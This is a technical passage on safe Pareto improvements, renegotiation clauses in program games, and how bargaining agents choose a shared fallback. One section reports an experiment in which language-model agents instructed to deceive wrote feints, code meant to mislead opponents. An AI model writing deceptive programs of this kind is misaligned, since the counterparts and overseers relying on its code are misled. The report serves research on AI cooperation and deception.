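In the version closest to a renegotiation clause, the parties commit in advance to a rule that converts each default outcome into another outcome. Every party credibly reveals what it would have done by default, without having to reveal its reasoning, and the parties then follow the rule.

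A party could lie about what it would have done, so the revelation has to be made credible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player who everyone knows intends to copy a public figure or follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. The others can then look up the default for themselves. Few parties to a serious conflict decide this way, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that the assumption is strong.

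Sometimes one party can bring about an SPI alone. In an example that Sauerberg and Oesterheld take from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two players each send a robot to work on Project 1 or Project 2. Robot 2 guards a resource that both robots need, and Robot 1 can steal from it. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 restricts access, which slows both down.

Player 1 can commit Robot 1 not to steal and to choose whichever project it would have chosen anyway. Robot 2 then does best by allowing free access. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

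| Projects the robots choose | Default | After player 1's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Both on Project 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Robot 1 on Project 1, Robot 2 on Project 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Robot 1 on Project 2, Robot 2 on Project 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both on Project 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Player 2 gains exactly 1 in every row, so Robot 2 has no new reason to prefer one project to the other.

An SPI that one party can bring about alone is much harder to find than one that involves everybody. If all the parties reveal their defaults, an SPI exists whenever at least one outcome that might occur is inefficient. A computer can check this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. If only one party commits, the others respond to its new behaviour. Finding an SPI then requires finding a different part of the game in which the others face the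 same choices as before, which resembles looking for a copy of one network inside another. Problems of this kind are NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving them.

| What the parties can do | Deciding whether an SPI exists |
|---|---|
| Give delegates new goals and fewer actions (Oesterheld and Conitzer) | NP-complete |
| Let delegates settle clashes by a draw (Oesterheld and Conitzer) | Polynomial time, if the possible outcomes are known |
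| One party acts on its revealed default (Sauerberg and Oesterheld) | NP-hard |
| All parties act on their revealed defaults (Sauerberg and Oesterheld) | Polynomial time |

(NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones whose solutions are easy to check.)

Parties that cannot reveal their defaults can play a token game instead. They first commit to what each combination of moves will lead to, then simultaneously write down their moves, which mean nothing in themselves. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players pay each other as well.

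In their version of Chicken, both drivers get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 has a third option, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this unprompted, but it makes 8 units available to share. Their token game changes every payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same.

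Both drivers must still lose something in a collision. If both could dare safely, the token game would no longer be Chicken, and the drivers might play it differently. Halving every payoff and adding a constant leaves each driver's preferences over risks unchanged. A renegotiation clause can remove more of the damage from a collision, but it changes what the drivers stand to gain or lose from the choice of a default.

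Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, to find out how often SPIs exist. Token games with payments produced SPIs substantially more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. The results suggest that SPIs are not confined to hand-picked examples, although random payoffs only crudely represent real disputes.

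### Fallbacks that a party has misjudged

The proof for renegotiation programs assumes that uᵢ represents what player *i* really cares about. Matching clauses offer some protection if this assumption is wrong, since a player who understands its own interests will not name a fallback that it likes less than the disagreement.

That protection fails if the clause misrepresents the player's preferences. Suppose the developer of a scheduling assistant assumes that Slot 3 suits everyone, but one user would have to cancel a medical appointment, so meeting then is worth −2 to them. If both assistants name Slot 3 as the fallback and can't agree on another slot, the programs work exactly as written, and that user gets −2 instead of the 0 they would have got without the clause.

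Private information creates a harder problem. Suppose nations A and B may fight over a territory worth 100, at a cost of 15 each. Only A knows how strong its army is. A strong army would give A a 70 percent chance of winning, and a weak one 40 percent. War is therefore worth 55 to A if its army is strong and 25 if it is weak.

An even lottery, worth 50 to each side, would leave a weak A better off than fighting but a strong A 5 worse off. A lottery weighted by A's true chances would leave each side 15 better off than fighting, whether A is strong or weak. But if B has to take A's word for its strength, a weak A can claim to be strong and receive 70 instead of 40. B would then get 30 from the lottery, compared with 45 from fighting a weak army, so the fallback would leave B worse off by its own valuation.

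Sauerberg and Oesterheld note a similar temptation in Chicken. Whatever a player really believes, it may claim to expect its favourite outcome so that the other player will swerve.

A could prove its strength by showing B its military plans, but B could then use the plans if they fought anyway. A program might solve this by disclosing the plans only to a counterpart that has already committed to the lottery. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players know each other's payoffs. They suggest that earlier work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on conditional disclosure should make it possible to construct SPIs without that assumption, but they leave this to future work.

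### Checking the trigger and the delivery

If the parties cannot run each other's defaults, one of them could gain by lying about what it would have done.

Suppose the fallback in the Costly War game is an even lottery. Aliceland demands everything, and Bobbesia would have given in, leaving Aliceland with 100. If Bobbesia can trigger the lottery just by claiming that it would have fought, Aliceland's expected payoff falls to 50, even though there was no war to avoid. In a program game, Bobbesia would have to submit a default that actually fights, and would have to play it against an opponent without the clause.

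DiGiovanni leaves open whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to a system with that goal, its counterparts might have to verify only the change of goal, not how the agent would otherwise have bargained.

The parties must also be able to rely on each other to carry out the fallback. A lottery improves on war only on average, and the loser gets nothing. If the loser would win a war with probability *w* at a cost of *c*, it can expect 100*w* − *c* from breaking its promise and fighting. Lotteries are therefore harder to enforce when war costs less. With even odds, the loser can expect 35 from fighting if the cost is 15, but −50 if the cost is 100, in which case it would do better to accept the result.

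The draw is easier to secure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that parties can use public sources of randomness, or cryptographic methods of tossing a coin remotely, so that neither side can rig the result. Carrying out the result requires an outside authority or a reputation worth protecting, unless the parties have handed control to programs they cannot override.

One side may also cheat in a limited war. If one side holds back its most destructive weapons and the other uses them, the side that kept its promise may do worse than it would have in an all-out war.

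### People outside the agreement

An SPI protects only the players. Suppose two sellers have pricing programs that would undercut each other until neither made a profit. Both add a clause under which they charge a high price instead. Each seller gains, so the clause meets every condition in the definition, but their customers pay more.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a scheme that deliberately involves an outsider. Two players of Chicken sell a bettor a security that pays 24 if both players dare in a token game and nothing otherwise. If each dares with probability 1/6, the security is worth 24/36, or two thirds, on average. The players split the sale price and both gain whatever the outcome, while the bettor usually loses its money. The bettor, unlike the sellers' customers, agreed to take part, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld say that the scheme is an ordinary bet for the bettor and not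 an SPI.

One remedy is to count the people affected as players. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their results to any number of players, where a clause takes effect only if every player's program names the same fallback. The customers could then block the high price, but so could anyone else with a program in the game, and each additional player makes it less likely that all the programs will name the same fallback.

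Another remedy is to change what counts as an improvement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. It defines safe improvements in general, with safe Pareto improvements as a special case. The sellers' clause would fail a standard that gave weight to the customers' interests.

### Programs that misread each other

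Exact code-reading ensures that the programs either both play the fallback or both play the default outcome. If each program instead has to interpret the other and may get it wrong, one can play the fallback while the other plays its default. In the Scheduling Game this does no harm, because the players would have missed each other anyway, but in a war it means that one side holds back while the other does not.

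Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well language models read strategic code by asking them whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop the models from relying on labels, they removed comments and disguised the names in the code. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with only the class names disguised and 84 percent with every name scrambled. Models were significantly less accurate on programs that randomise.

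If two programs each recognised the other's clause with 88 percent reliability, and their errors were independent, both would succeed only 77 percent of the time. Exactly one would succeed in another 21 percent of cases, which is the dangerous combination. This is a rough illustration, because recognising a clause is a different task from predicting cooperation, and the models date from 2025 and are much less capable than current ones.

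Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the language model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. They ran each pairing ten times. In each run, the two agents each wrote a new program ten times and could see the opponent's previous program before each rewrite. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

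The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. After the first round, the agents studied their opponents' previous programs between rounds instead of writing programs that inspected code during play. A second model, which classified the strategies, found that only 9.9 percent of those written after the first round were unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Parties that submit their programs only once cannot study each other between rounds, so the first round is the best guide to how they might behave.

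Only agents instructed to deceive often wrote feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead the opponent. These agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, but feints would matter for renegotiation. A program that accepts only an exact template is brittle, but misleading comments or variable names cannot fool it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. Such an interpreter could recognise a clause another developer had worded differently, but it might also accept a fake one.

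Neither of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments included a renegotiation clause. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported an informal impression that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even with substantial context.

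## Why an agent might add the clause on its own

Two agents can both be better off if both have a clause, yet each can still decide not to add one. The proof that clauses are safe compares a pair of programs with clauses to the same pair without them. But each agent controls only its own program, so it has to compare how that program would do with and without a clause against whatever the counterpart submits.

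In symbols, where fᵢ adds a clause to player *i*'s program, the two claims are:

- **All add it:** Uᵢ(f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)) ≥ Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) for every pair of programs.
- **One agent prefers to add it:** the expected value of Uᵢ(fᵢ(pᵢ), pⱼ) is at least that of Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ), with pⱼ drawn from player *i*'s belief βᵢ.

The Scheduling Game shows how the second claim can fail while the first holds. Suppose player 1's default is "always Slot 1", and player 1 is considering adding a clause that moves failed meetings to Slot 3. Player 1 thinks that with probability *r* player 2 will submit the careful program without a clause, which gives way only if player 1's program is exactly "always Slot 1". Otherwise player 2 will submit "always Slot 2" with a matching clause.

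Without the clause, player 1's expected payoff is 3*r*. With it, player 1 loses the careful program's concession but meets the other program in Slot 3, so the expected payoff is 1 − *r*. If *r* is above one quarter, player 1 does better without the clause.

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe this as the difference between being better off with the clause *ex post*, once the programs have run, and preferring it *ex ante*, when the player can rely only on its beliefs. A player might reject a clause *ex ante* because it fears losing bargaining power.

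### The assumption that nobody punishes a clause

DiGiovanni and colleagues rely on Assumption 4 to get from the first claim to the second. Under this assumption, each player is certain that a clause can affect how the programs treat each other only if it takes effect.

Let pᵢ be player *i*'s default and pⱼ any program that player *i* thinks the counterpart might submit. If pⱼ has a clause, let qⱼ be the default inside it. Write pⱼ(pᵢ) for the action that pⱼ takes after reading pᵢ. Whenever fᵢ(pᵢ) and pⱼ do not renegotiate, either because pⱼ has no clause or because the fallbacks differ, the assumption requires that:

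1. pⱼ(fᵢ(pᵢ)) = pⱼ(pᵢ);
2. if pⱼ has a clause and pᵢ is a program that player *i* would use in a subjective equilibrium, then pᵢ(pⱼ) = pᵢ(qⱼ).

Part 1 requires the counterpart's program to take the same action whether or not player *i* has a clause. Part 2 likewise requires that player *i*'s own default not react to the counterpart's clause.

DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that a player would respond differently to two programs that treat that player the same way, though DiGiovanni lists objections that could give the player a motive to do so.

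The assumption excludes the careful program as written, which is a problem because that program is what made "always Slot 1" attractive. A small change solves this by having the careful program check the default in any clause it encounters and yield whenever that default is "always Slot 1". A player who expects this version can still have reason to choose "always Slot 1", and can add a clause without losing the concession.

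### The proof, counterpart by counterpart

Proposition 2 of DiGiovanni and colleagues applies to any subjective equilibrium in which at least one player has no clause. Under Assumption 4, if each player who lacks a clause adds one to their program and everyone's beliefs stay the same, the result is also a subjective equilibrium.

The proof shows that fᵢ(pᵢ) does at least as well as pᵢ against every program that player *i* thinks possible.

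**If the counterpart has no clause,** player *i*'s new program goes to line 8 and plays pᵢ(pⱼ), as pᵢ would have done. By part 1, the counterpart also acts as it would have done, so the payoff is the same.

**The counterpart has a clause, but the fallbacks differ.** If player *i* also has a clause, it reaches line 6 and plays pᵢ(qⱼ), while the counterpart plays qⱼ(pᵢ). If player *i* has no clause, it plays pᵢ(pⱼ), and the counterpart goes to line 8 and still plays qⱼ(pᵢ). By part 2, pᵢ(qⱼ) and pᵢ(pⱼ) are the same action, so the payoff is again the same.

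**The counterpart has a clause, and the fallbacks match.** Let *a* be the outcome when pᵢ plays qⱼ. Without its own clause, player *i* would get uᵢ(a), by the same reasoning as before. The matching fallbacks don't change this, because Part 2 restricts only how player *i*'s default behaves. With the clause, the outcome is rn(a), and uᵢ(rn(a)) is at least uᵢ(a) by the definition of a renegotiation function.

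The clause therefore never lowers player *i*'s payoff against any program that player *i* considers possible, so it cannot lower player *i*'s expected payoff. Since pᵢ was a best response to player *i*'s beliefs, fᵢ(pᵢ) is one too. With more than two players, the same cases apply to the counterparts as a group.

In the table's example, player 1's default is "always Slot 1" and its clause moves failed meetings to Slot 3. The careful program here is the version that reads the contents of clauses.

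| Player 2's program | Probability, according to player 1 | Player 1's payoff without a clause | Player 1's payoff with a clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no clause | 40% | 3 | 3 |
| "Always Slot 2", no clause | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| "Always Slot 2", clause naming Slot 2 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| "Always Slot 2", clause naming Slot 3 | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1.2** | **1.4** |

Player 1 would get exactly 1 by always going along with Slot 2. Being blunt is better than that even without the clause, and the clause adds 0.2.

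### Indifference, and what a clause costs

All of that 0.2 comes from the one program with a matching clause. If player 1 were sure that player 2 would not submit that program, player 1 would be indifferent between having a clause and not having one. Two players who are each sure that the other has no clause can therefore both leave theirs out without making a mistake.

Proposition 2 shows that adding a clause is among a player's best options, but not that it is the only best one. To conclude that players will add clauses, DiGiovanni and colleagues have to assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will add the clause. They justify this by saying that players plausibly prefer strategies that leave more opportunities to coordinate.

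That is reasonable only if the clause takes no effort to add and no time to run. Someone has to write it and check it for mistakes, and the programs have to spend time running both defaults at line 2. If the agent does equally well with or without the clause, any extra effort or running time is a reason to leave it out.

Suppose adding a clause lowers a player's payoff by *c*, a collision in which the clauses match has probability *m*, and the fallback then raises the player's payoff by *g* on average. Under Assumption 4, the clause is worth adding if *mg* is greater than *c*. In the Scheduling Game, Slot 3 raises each player's payoff by 1, so if *c* is 0.1, the clause is worth adding only if *m* is above 10 percent. In the Costly War game, replacing all-out war with the limited war raises each nation's payoff by 40, so with the same *c*, *m* only has to be above 0.25 percent.

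The tie-break therefore matters less when the stakes are high. A nation facing a ruinous war has reason to add the clause even without a special preference for coordination, as long as it sees some realistic chance that the other side has a matching one. If it sees no such chance, even high stakes give it no reason to add the clause. If both nations expect no matching clause, neither adds one, which confirms what both expected.

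Small doubts about punishment could also change the conclusion, because Assumption 4 requires certainty. If Aliceland's clause caused Bobbesia to fight when it would otherwise have given way, Aliceland would lose 150. If *m* is 10 percent, the clause saves Aliceland 4 on average, so a 2.7 percent chance of provoking Bobbesia in this way would cancel the saving.

### Deciding alone without a prior agreement

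A clause has no effect unless the counterpart has one too, so adding it does no harm if the other side lacks one. Each player can therefore decide to add a clause based on its own beliefs, without negotiating over it or waiting for the other to promise anything.

The program that cooperates only with its own copy works the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earns as much as a program that always defects when the opponent always defects or always cooperates, and it earns more when the opponent is a copy of itself. A player who expects only these opponents can therefore submit it without consulting anyone, but the two players will cooperate only if both submit it.

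Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this approach is harder to use in disputes like the one over the desert. If the parliaments could calculate what they would get by leaving matters to their delegates, they could commit to a mixture of efficient outcomes that is better for both on average. But a parliament that expects its delegate to win the desert most of the time might refuse an even coin toss. A renegotiation clause avoids this disagreement because it replaces only the collision.

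The players still need to name the same fallback, and Proposition 2 does not help them do so. The proposition holds for every renegotiation function, so a clause naming Slot 2 and a clause naming Slot 3 would both be at least as good as no clause.

### Better than the default, but better than everything else?

In *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld objects to the earlier work on delegates because a parliament might prefer a third instruction to both the default and the safe one.

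DiGiovanni restates the problem formally. Let Γ be the true game, Γˢ the modified game the parliaments tell their delegates to play, and Π the way the delegates play any game. A safe Pareto improvement guarantees that everyone does at least as well under Π(Γˢ) as under Π(Γ), whatever Π is, but not that everyone does at least as well as under Π(Γ*), where Γ* is a third game the parliaments could have chosen.

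In the desert dispute, suppose Aliceland's parliament thinks that its own delegate would demand the desert a quarter of the time and that Bobbesia's would independently do so a tenth of the time, whatever Aliceland's instructions. Aliceland then has at least three options:

| Aliceland's instructions | Expected payoff for Aliceland |
|---|---|
| Play the real game as well as possible | 1.05 |
| Use the safe instructions, if Bobbesia does too | 1.15 |
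| Raise an army and always demand the desert | 1.5 |

The safe instructions are better than the default, as promised, but Aliceland would prefer to give the aggressive order. If it formed no such probabilities, as Oesterheld and Conitzer assume, it could not show that either option is better than the other.

DiGiovanni suggests a transformation that is safe for any original programs, which lets Aliceland add a clause to the aggressive order too. If Bobbesia has a matching clause that replaces war with a fair coin toss, the aggressive order is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 instead of 1.5. Aliceland can also add the clause to any better order that someone thinks of.

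This answers much of the objection, but safety for every pair of programs is not enough by itself. Suppose player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is sure that player 2 will submit the copy-recognising program without a clause. Player 1's best response is to submit that program too, which earns 2.

Now suppose player 1 adds a clause that replaces mutual defection with mutual cooperation. The two programs' text no longer matches, so player 2's program defects. Player 1's program finds no clause in player 2's program and goes to line 8, where its default cooperates because player 2's program is a copy of that default. Player 1 therefore gets 0.

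The transformation is still safe in the formal sense. If both players had added the clause, line 2 would have run the two copies against each other, and both would have cooperated. But player 1 does better with a program that has no clause, so safety alone still doesn't give a player with these beliefs a reason to add it.

Assumption 4 closes it by excluding them. Under this assumption, for any program without a clause, some program with a clause does at least as well. DiGiovanni treats Oesterheld's gap and the question of what each agent prefers *ex ante* as related but distinct problems, and the example shows why solving the first depends partly on solving the second.

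The result also leaves open which default and which fallback are best. DiGiovanni notes that players in a program game choose a whole program at once, rather than first choosing a transformation and then a program for it to transform, and the best default with a clause may differ from the best default without one.

Oesterheld discusses another possible repair, which he calls decision factorization. The agent would first choose between adopting a surrogate goal and not adopting it, and only then consider other commitments, including more aggressive ones.

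### Agents whose choices are correlated

Proposition 2 also depends on how players form expectations. Player *i* uses the same belief βᵢ to evaluate every program it might submit. In other words, the probability that the counterpart submits pⱼ is the same whether or not player *i* adds a clause:

P(pⱼ | player *i* adds a clause) = P(pⱼ | player *i* does not).

The assumption is that player *i*'s choice provides no evidence about which program the counterpart has chosen. That program can still read player *i*'s clause and react to it.

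This makes sense for strangers, but two AI systems with similar training may reason similarly. If one finds the argument for a clause convincing, that is evidence that the other does too, even if neither can influence the other.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this evidence should affect the decision. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, so when programs are submitted simultaneously, a causal agent would use the same βᵢ whether or not it adds the clause. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it took that action, so an evidential agent would use one belief to evaluate adding the clause and another to evaluate leaving it out.

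The clause can be much more attractive to an agent that treats its own decision as evidence about the other side's. Suppose Aliceland demands the whole territory and is 80 percent sure that Bobbesia will give way. If both sides have the clause, it saves Aliceland 40 in the remaining 20 percent of cases. If Aliceland thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Bobbesia has the clause, regardless of what Aliceland does, adding it is worth 0.8 on average. If Aliceland instead treats its own decision to add the clause as evidence that raises this chance to 90 percent, the clause is worth 7.2, so Aliceland is not indifferent about adding it.

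Correlation can also make the clause less attractive. The reasoning that leads Aliceland to add a clause might also lead Bobbesia to add one and to make a firmer demand because collisions now do less damage. Suppose that adding the clause lowers Aliceland's estimate of the chance that Bobbesia will give way from 80 to 60 percent, and that the chance of a matching clause is 90 percent. Aliceland then loses 14 on average in a collision, and its expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 14 = 54.4. Its expected payoff without the clause was 70, so it would leave the clause out.

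Assumption 4 does not exclude this possibility, because no program in the example punishes Aliceland for its clause. Aliceland has only become more pessimistic about which program it is facing. With these numbers, the clause is worth adding only if Aliceland still thinks Bobbesia is at least 74 percent likely to give way.

Very strong correlation would affect the demands as well as the clauses. If Aliceland is almost certain that Bobbesia will make the same choice as it does, demanding everything almost certainly means war, while demanding half is worth about 50. Both nations would then demand half, leaving little conflict for a clause to prevent. A clause would be more useful to agents that reason alike about clauses but disagree about what a fair division is.

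DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument does not seem to depend on the agents committing independently, but says this needs to be checked more precisely, partly because agents might commit one after another. More speculatively, advanced AI systems might be able to respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. They could then treat two agents with identical programs differently because the agents had different reasons for submitting them.

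Some people argue that certain decision theories make commitments in the usual sense unnecessary. One candidate is updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning about its situation. DiGiovanni sets that dispute aside and counts resolving to follow such a theory as a commitment.

Researchers don't yet know how an agent's views on decision theory affect its willingness to use safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni warns that agents do not automatically correct these views as they become more capable, so the incentives of future AI systems could depend on the views of the people and systems that came before them.

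## Settling on a fallback when each side prefers a different one

A renegotiation clause takes effect only if both sides name the same fallback, and they can disagree about the fallback just as they disagreed about the deal.

Suppose nations A and B both claim a territory worth 100. Both know that A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war and that each side would lose 30 by fighting, so war is worth 40 to A and 0 to B. A wants to replace war with a lottery for the territory in which each side's odds match its chance of winning the war, which is worth 70 to A and 30 to B. B wants a lottery with even odds, which is worth 50 to each. Both nations would be better off with either lottery than with war, but if their clauses name different lotteries, they fight.

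Each nation can have good reason to insist on the lottery it prefers. Suppose A thinks B will name the weighted lottery with probability *s* and the even one otherwise. Naming the weighted lottery is then worth 40 + 30*s* to A, and naming the even one is worth 50 − 10*s*, so A does better by insisting if *s* is above one quarter. Similarly, B does better by insisting if it thinks A is more than 37.5 percent likely to name the even lottery. If A thinks B is 30 percent likely to give way, and B thinks A is 40 percent likely to, both insist and they go to war.

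Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem. In their example of two countries disputing a desert, they imagine adding an option that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully if both delegates choose it. Aliceland would prefer an SPI based on that option, and Bobbesia would prefer the original SPI. A country may also be unsure which SPI it prefers. If one mostly makes war less harmful and another mostly improves the other outcomes, the country has to estimate how likely war is, and SPIs were meant to avoid the need for that kind of estimate.

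Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a party can still benefit by being compliant, which means accepting any safe Pareto improvement (SPI) the other side demands, as long as that SPI cannot be safely improved further. In many bargaining problems, even the other side's favourite SPI removes the conflict, so the compliant party gains too.

However, a compliant party may gain very little. In the territorial dispute, peace is worth 60 more than war to the two nations combined. If B expects A to comply, B can name a lottery that gives A a 40 percent chance of winning. A values this lottery as much as war, so B keeps the whole 60.

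Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that a symmetric SPI may be a natural choice in a symmetric game. But A and B are not equally strong, and each can argue that its own lottery is the natural one. A can argue that its lottery reflects what would happen in a war, and B that its lottery treats the two nations alike.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a method called conditional set-valued renegotiation. Each side lists several acceptable fallbacks, can adjust its list to the other side's, and leaves the final choice to a fixed rule. The method does not require either side to accept whatever the other demands.

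### Accepting more than one fallback

A player's renegotiation set consists of the fallbacks it accepts. Every fallback in the set must leave both players at least as well off as the default outcome. The fallbacks that appear in both players' sets form the agreement set.

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the advantage of sets with the Scheduling Game. Suppose the two defaults name different slots, so both players would get 0. Player 1 thinks player 2 will probably refuse every efficient fallback except Slot 2, player 2's favourite, but there is some chance that player 2 will also accept Slot 1.

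DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that player 1 accept Slot 1 and everything that is no better than Slot 1 for either player. Among the three slots, that means Slots 1 and 3. Player 2 accepts Slots 2 and 3 if it applies the same principle to its own favourite, or all three if it is more generous. The table compares player 1's options, with player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts Slots 2 and 3 | Player 2 accepts all three slots |
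|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 only | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Slot 3 only | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Slots 1 and 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| All three slots | 1, 3 | 3, 1 or 1, 3 |

Suppose player 1 accepts Slots 1 and 3. If player 2 accepts Slots 2 and 3, the agreement set contains only Slot 3, so they meet in Slot 3. If player 2 accepts all three slots, the agreement set contains Slots 1 and 3. Slot 1 is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2, so they meet in Slot 1.

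A clause that names a single fallback forces player 1 to choose between these benefits. If player 2 accepts all three slots with 20 percent probability, naming only Slot 1 is worth 0.6 to player 1, naming only Slot 3 is worth 1, and accepting both is worth 1.4.

Player 1 has no reason to add Slot 2. If player 2 accepts Slots 2 and 3, player 1 gets a payoff of 1 whether they meet in Slot 2 or Slot 3. If player 2 accepts all three, player 1 could lose its favourite slot by adding Slot 2, since Slots 1 and 2 are both efficient and the rule might pick either.

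If both players are this cautious, player 1 accepts Slots 1 and 3, player 2 accepts Slots 2 and 3, and they meet in Slot 3. That is better than missing each other, but worse for both than a shared coin toss between Slots 1 and 2.

### Adjusting the set to the other side's

Adding Slot 3 did not make player 1 worse off in that example because Slot 1 was at least as good for both players. But a modest fallback can displace one that the player likes better. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this can make a player reluctant to add the modest fallback if the player must use the same set against every counterpart.

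Suppose the players can also use a shared coin to decide between meeting in Slot 1 and not meeting at all. This half-chance of Slot 1 is worth 1.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2 on average. Player 1 accepts Slot 1 and the half-chance, and is considering adding Slot 3. Player 2 accepts Slots 2 and 3, and may accept the half-chance too. (Player 2 might accept the half-chance but refuse Slot 1 itself in order to limit how much player 1 can gain from an aggressive default.)

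| Player 2 accepts | Player 1 never adds Slot 3 | Player 1 always adds Slot 3 | Player 1 adds Slot 3 only if the sets would otherwise not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Slots 2 and 3, and the half-chance | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 if the rule picks Slot 3 | 1.5, 0.5 |

Adding Slot 3 saves the meeting if player 2 rejects the half-chance. If player 2 accepts it, adding Slot 3 means the rule has to choose between two fallbacks, neither of which is better for both players. If the rule picks Slot 3, player 1 gets 1 instead of 1.5.

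A conditional set avoids this loss. Player 1's program reads player 2's clause and adds Slot 3 only where the players would otherwise fail to agree. If player 2 accepts the half-chance with 40 percent probability, and the rule would pick Slot 3 over the half-chance, never adding Slot 3 is worth 0.6 to player 1, always adding it is worth 1, and adding it conditionally is worth 1.2.

Formally, each player has a function that takes the default outcome and the counterpart's function and returns a set of fallbacks. If each player's set depends on the other's, the programs might never finish, so DiGiovanni and colleagues again assume that they halt.

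Conditional sets can also give a player a reason to reject an offer in order to get a better one. In the example, player 2 gets 0.5 if it accepts the half-chance, but 1 if it rejects it, because player 1 then offers Slot 3. If player 2 anticipates this, it will reject the half-chance, and player 1 will get 1 instead of 1.5. DiGiovanni wrote in 2026 that the published algorithm should be reworked because it has a weakness of this kind, in that a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively against it.

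### Choosing from the overlap

When the agreement set contains several fallbacks, both programs must pick the same one. They do this with a selection function, a fixed rule that returns one member of the set. The chosen fallback must be efficient compared with the rest of the set.

For such a member to exist, the sets must include their own boundaries. If player 1 accepted only fallbacks that gave player 2 less than 1, there might be no best choice, because for each one there could be another acceptable one that gave player 2 slightly more. Accepting any fallback that gives player 2 at most 1 avoids this.

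DiGiovanni and colleagues combine the three components in their Algorithm 2. In plain words, each player's program does the following:

```
Input: the counterpart's program

1  if the counterpart's program has a clause of this kind:
2      outcome = what the two default programs do against each other
3      agreement set = the fallbacks in both players' sets
                       for this outcome
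4      if the agreement set is not empty:
5          outcome = the selection function's choice from it
6      play this player's part of the outcome
7  else:
8      run this player's default on the counterpart's program
       and play the result
```

The structure is the same as before, except that lines 3 to 5 check for an overlap instead of an exact match. If there is none, the outcome from line 2 stands.

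Suppose nations A and B use this algorithm. By default, A demands 80 of the territory's 100 units and B demands 60. A accepts any lottery that gives it at least a 55 percent chance of winning the territory, and B accepts any that gives it at least a 30 percent chance. The selection function picks B's favorite lottery from the agreement set.

- **Line 1:** Each program finds a clause of the right kind in the other.
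- **Line 2:** The demands add up to 140, so the default outcome is war, worth 40 to A and 0 to B.
- **Line 3:** The agreement set contains every lottery that gives A between a 55 and a 70 percent chance.
- **Lines 4 and 5:** The selection function picks the lottery that gives A a 55 percent chance and B a 45 percent chance.
- **Line 6:** Both programs carry out that lottery, which is worth 15 more than war to A and 45 more to B.

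The nations avoid war even though A would have preferred a 70 percent chance and B would have preferred an even one.

### Why adding a better option must not backfire

A player will be reluctant to widen its set if the selection function might then pick something worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore require the function to be transitive. Suppose it picks sel(S) from an agreement set S, and the players then add a set S′ of new fallbacks, each at least as good as sel(S) for both players. Transitivity requires the new choice, sel(S ∪ S′), to be at least as good as sel(S) for both players too.

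Some reasonable-looking rules violate this, even though it may sound obvious. Suppose a rule lines up the efficient fallbacks from A's favourite to B's favourite and picks the middle one, or the one A prefers if two are in the middle. Initially, A and B both accept W, X and Y, which might be lotteries or limited wars of various kinds.

| Fallback | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| W | 70 | 10 |
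| X | 50 | 30 |
| Y | 45 | 40 |
| Z (added later) | 55 | 42 |

The rule picks X, which gives B 30. Then both nations add Z, which is better for both of them than X or Y, so X and Y are no longer efficient. Only W and Z remain, and the rule picks W because A prefers it. B now gets 10 instead of 30, so it would have done better to leave Z off its list.

Macé and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice and Bob both widen their sets, and the function then picks the fallback Alice likes best. This leaves Bob worse off than before, so he has a reason not to widen his set.

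One simple way to build a transitive rule is to rank all possible fallbacks in a fixed order, with every Pareto improvement above the outcome it improves on, and pick the highest-ranked member of the agreement set. A new fallback can then replace the old choice only if it ranks higher. If all the new fallbacks are at least as good as the old choice for both players, any replacement will be too. The middle-of-the-line rule fails because a fallback's position depends on which others are available.

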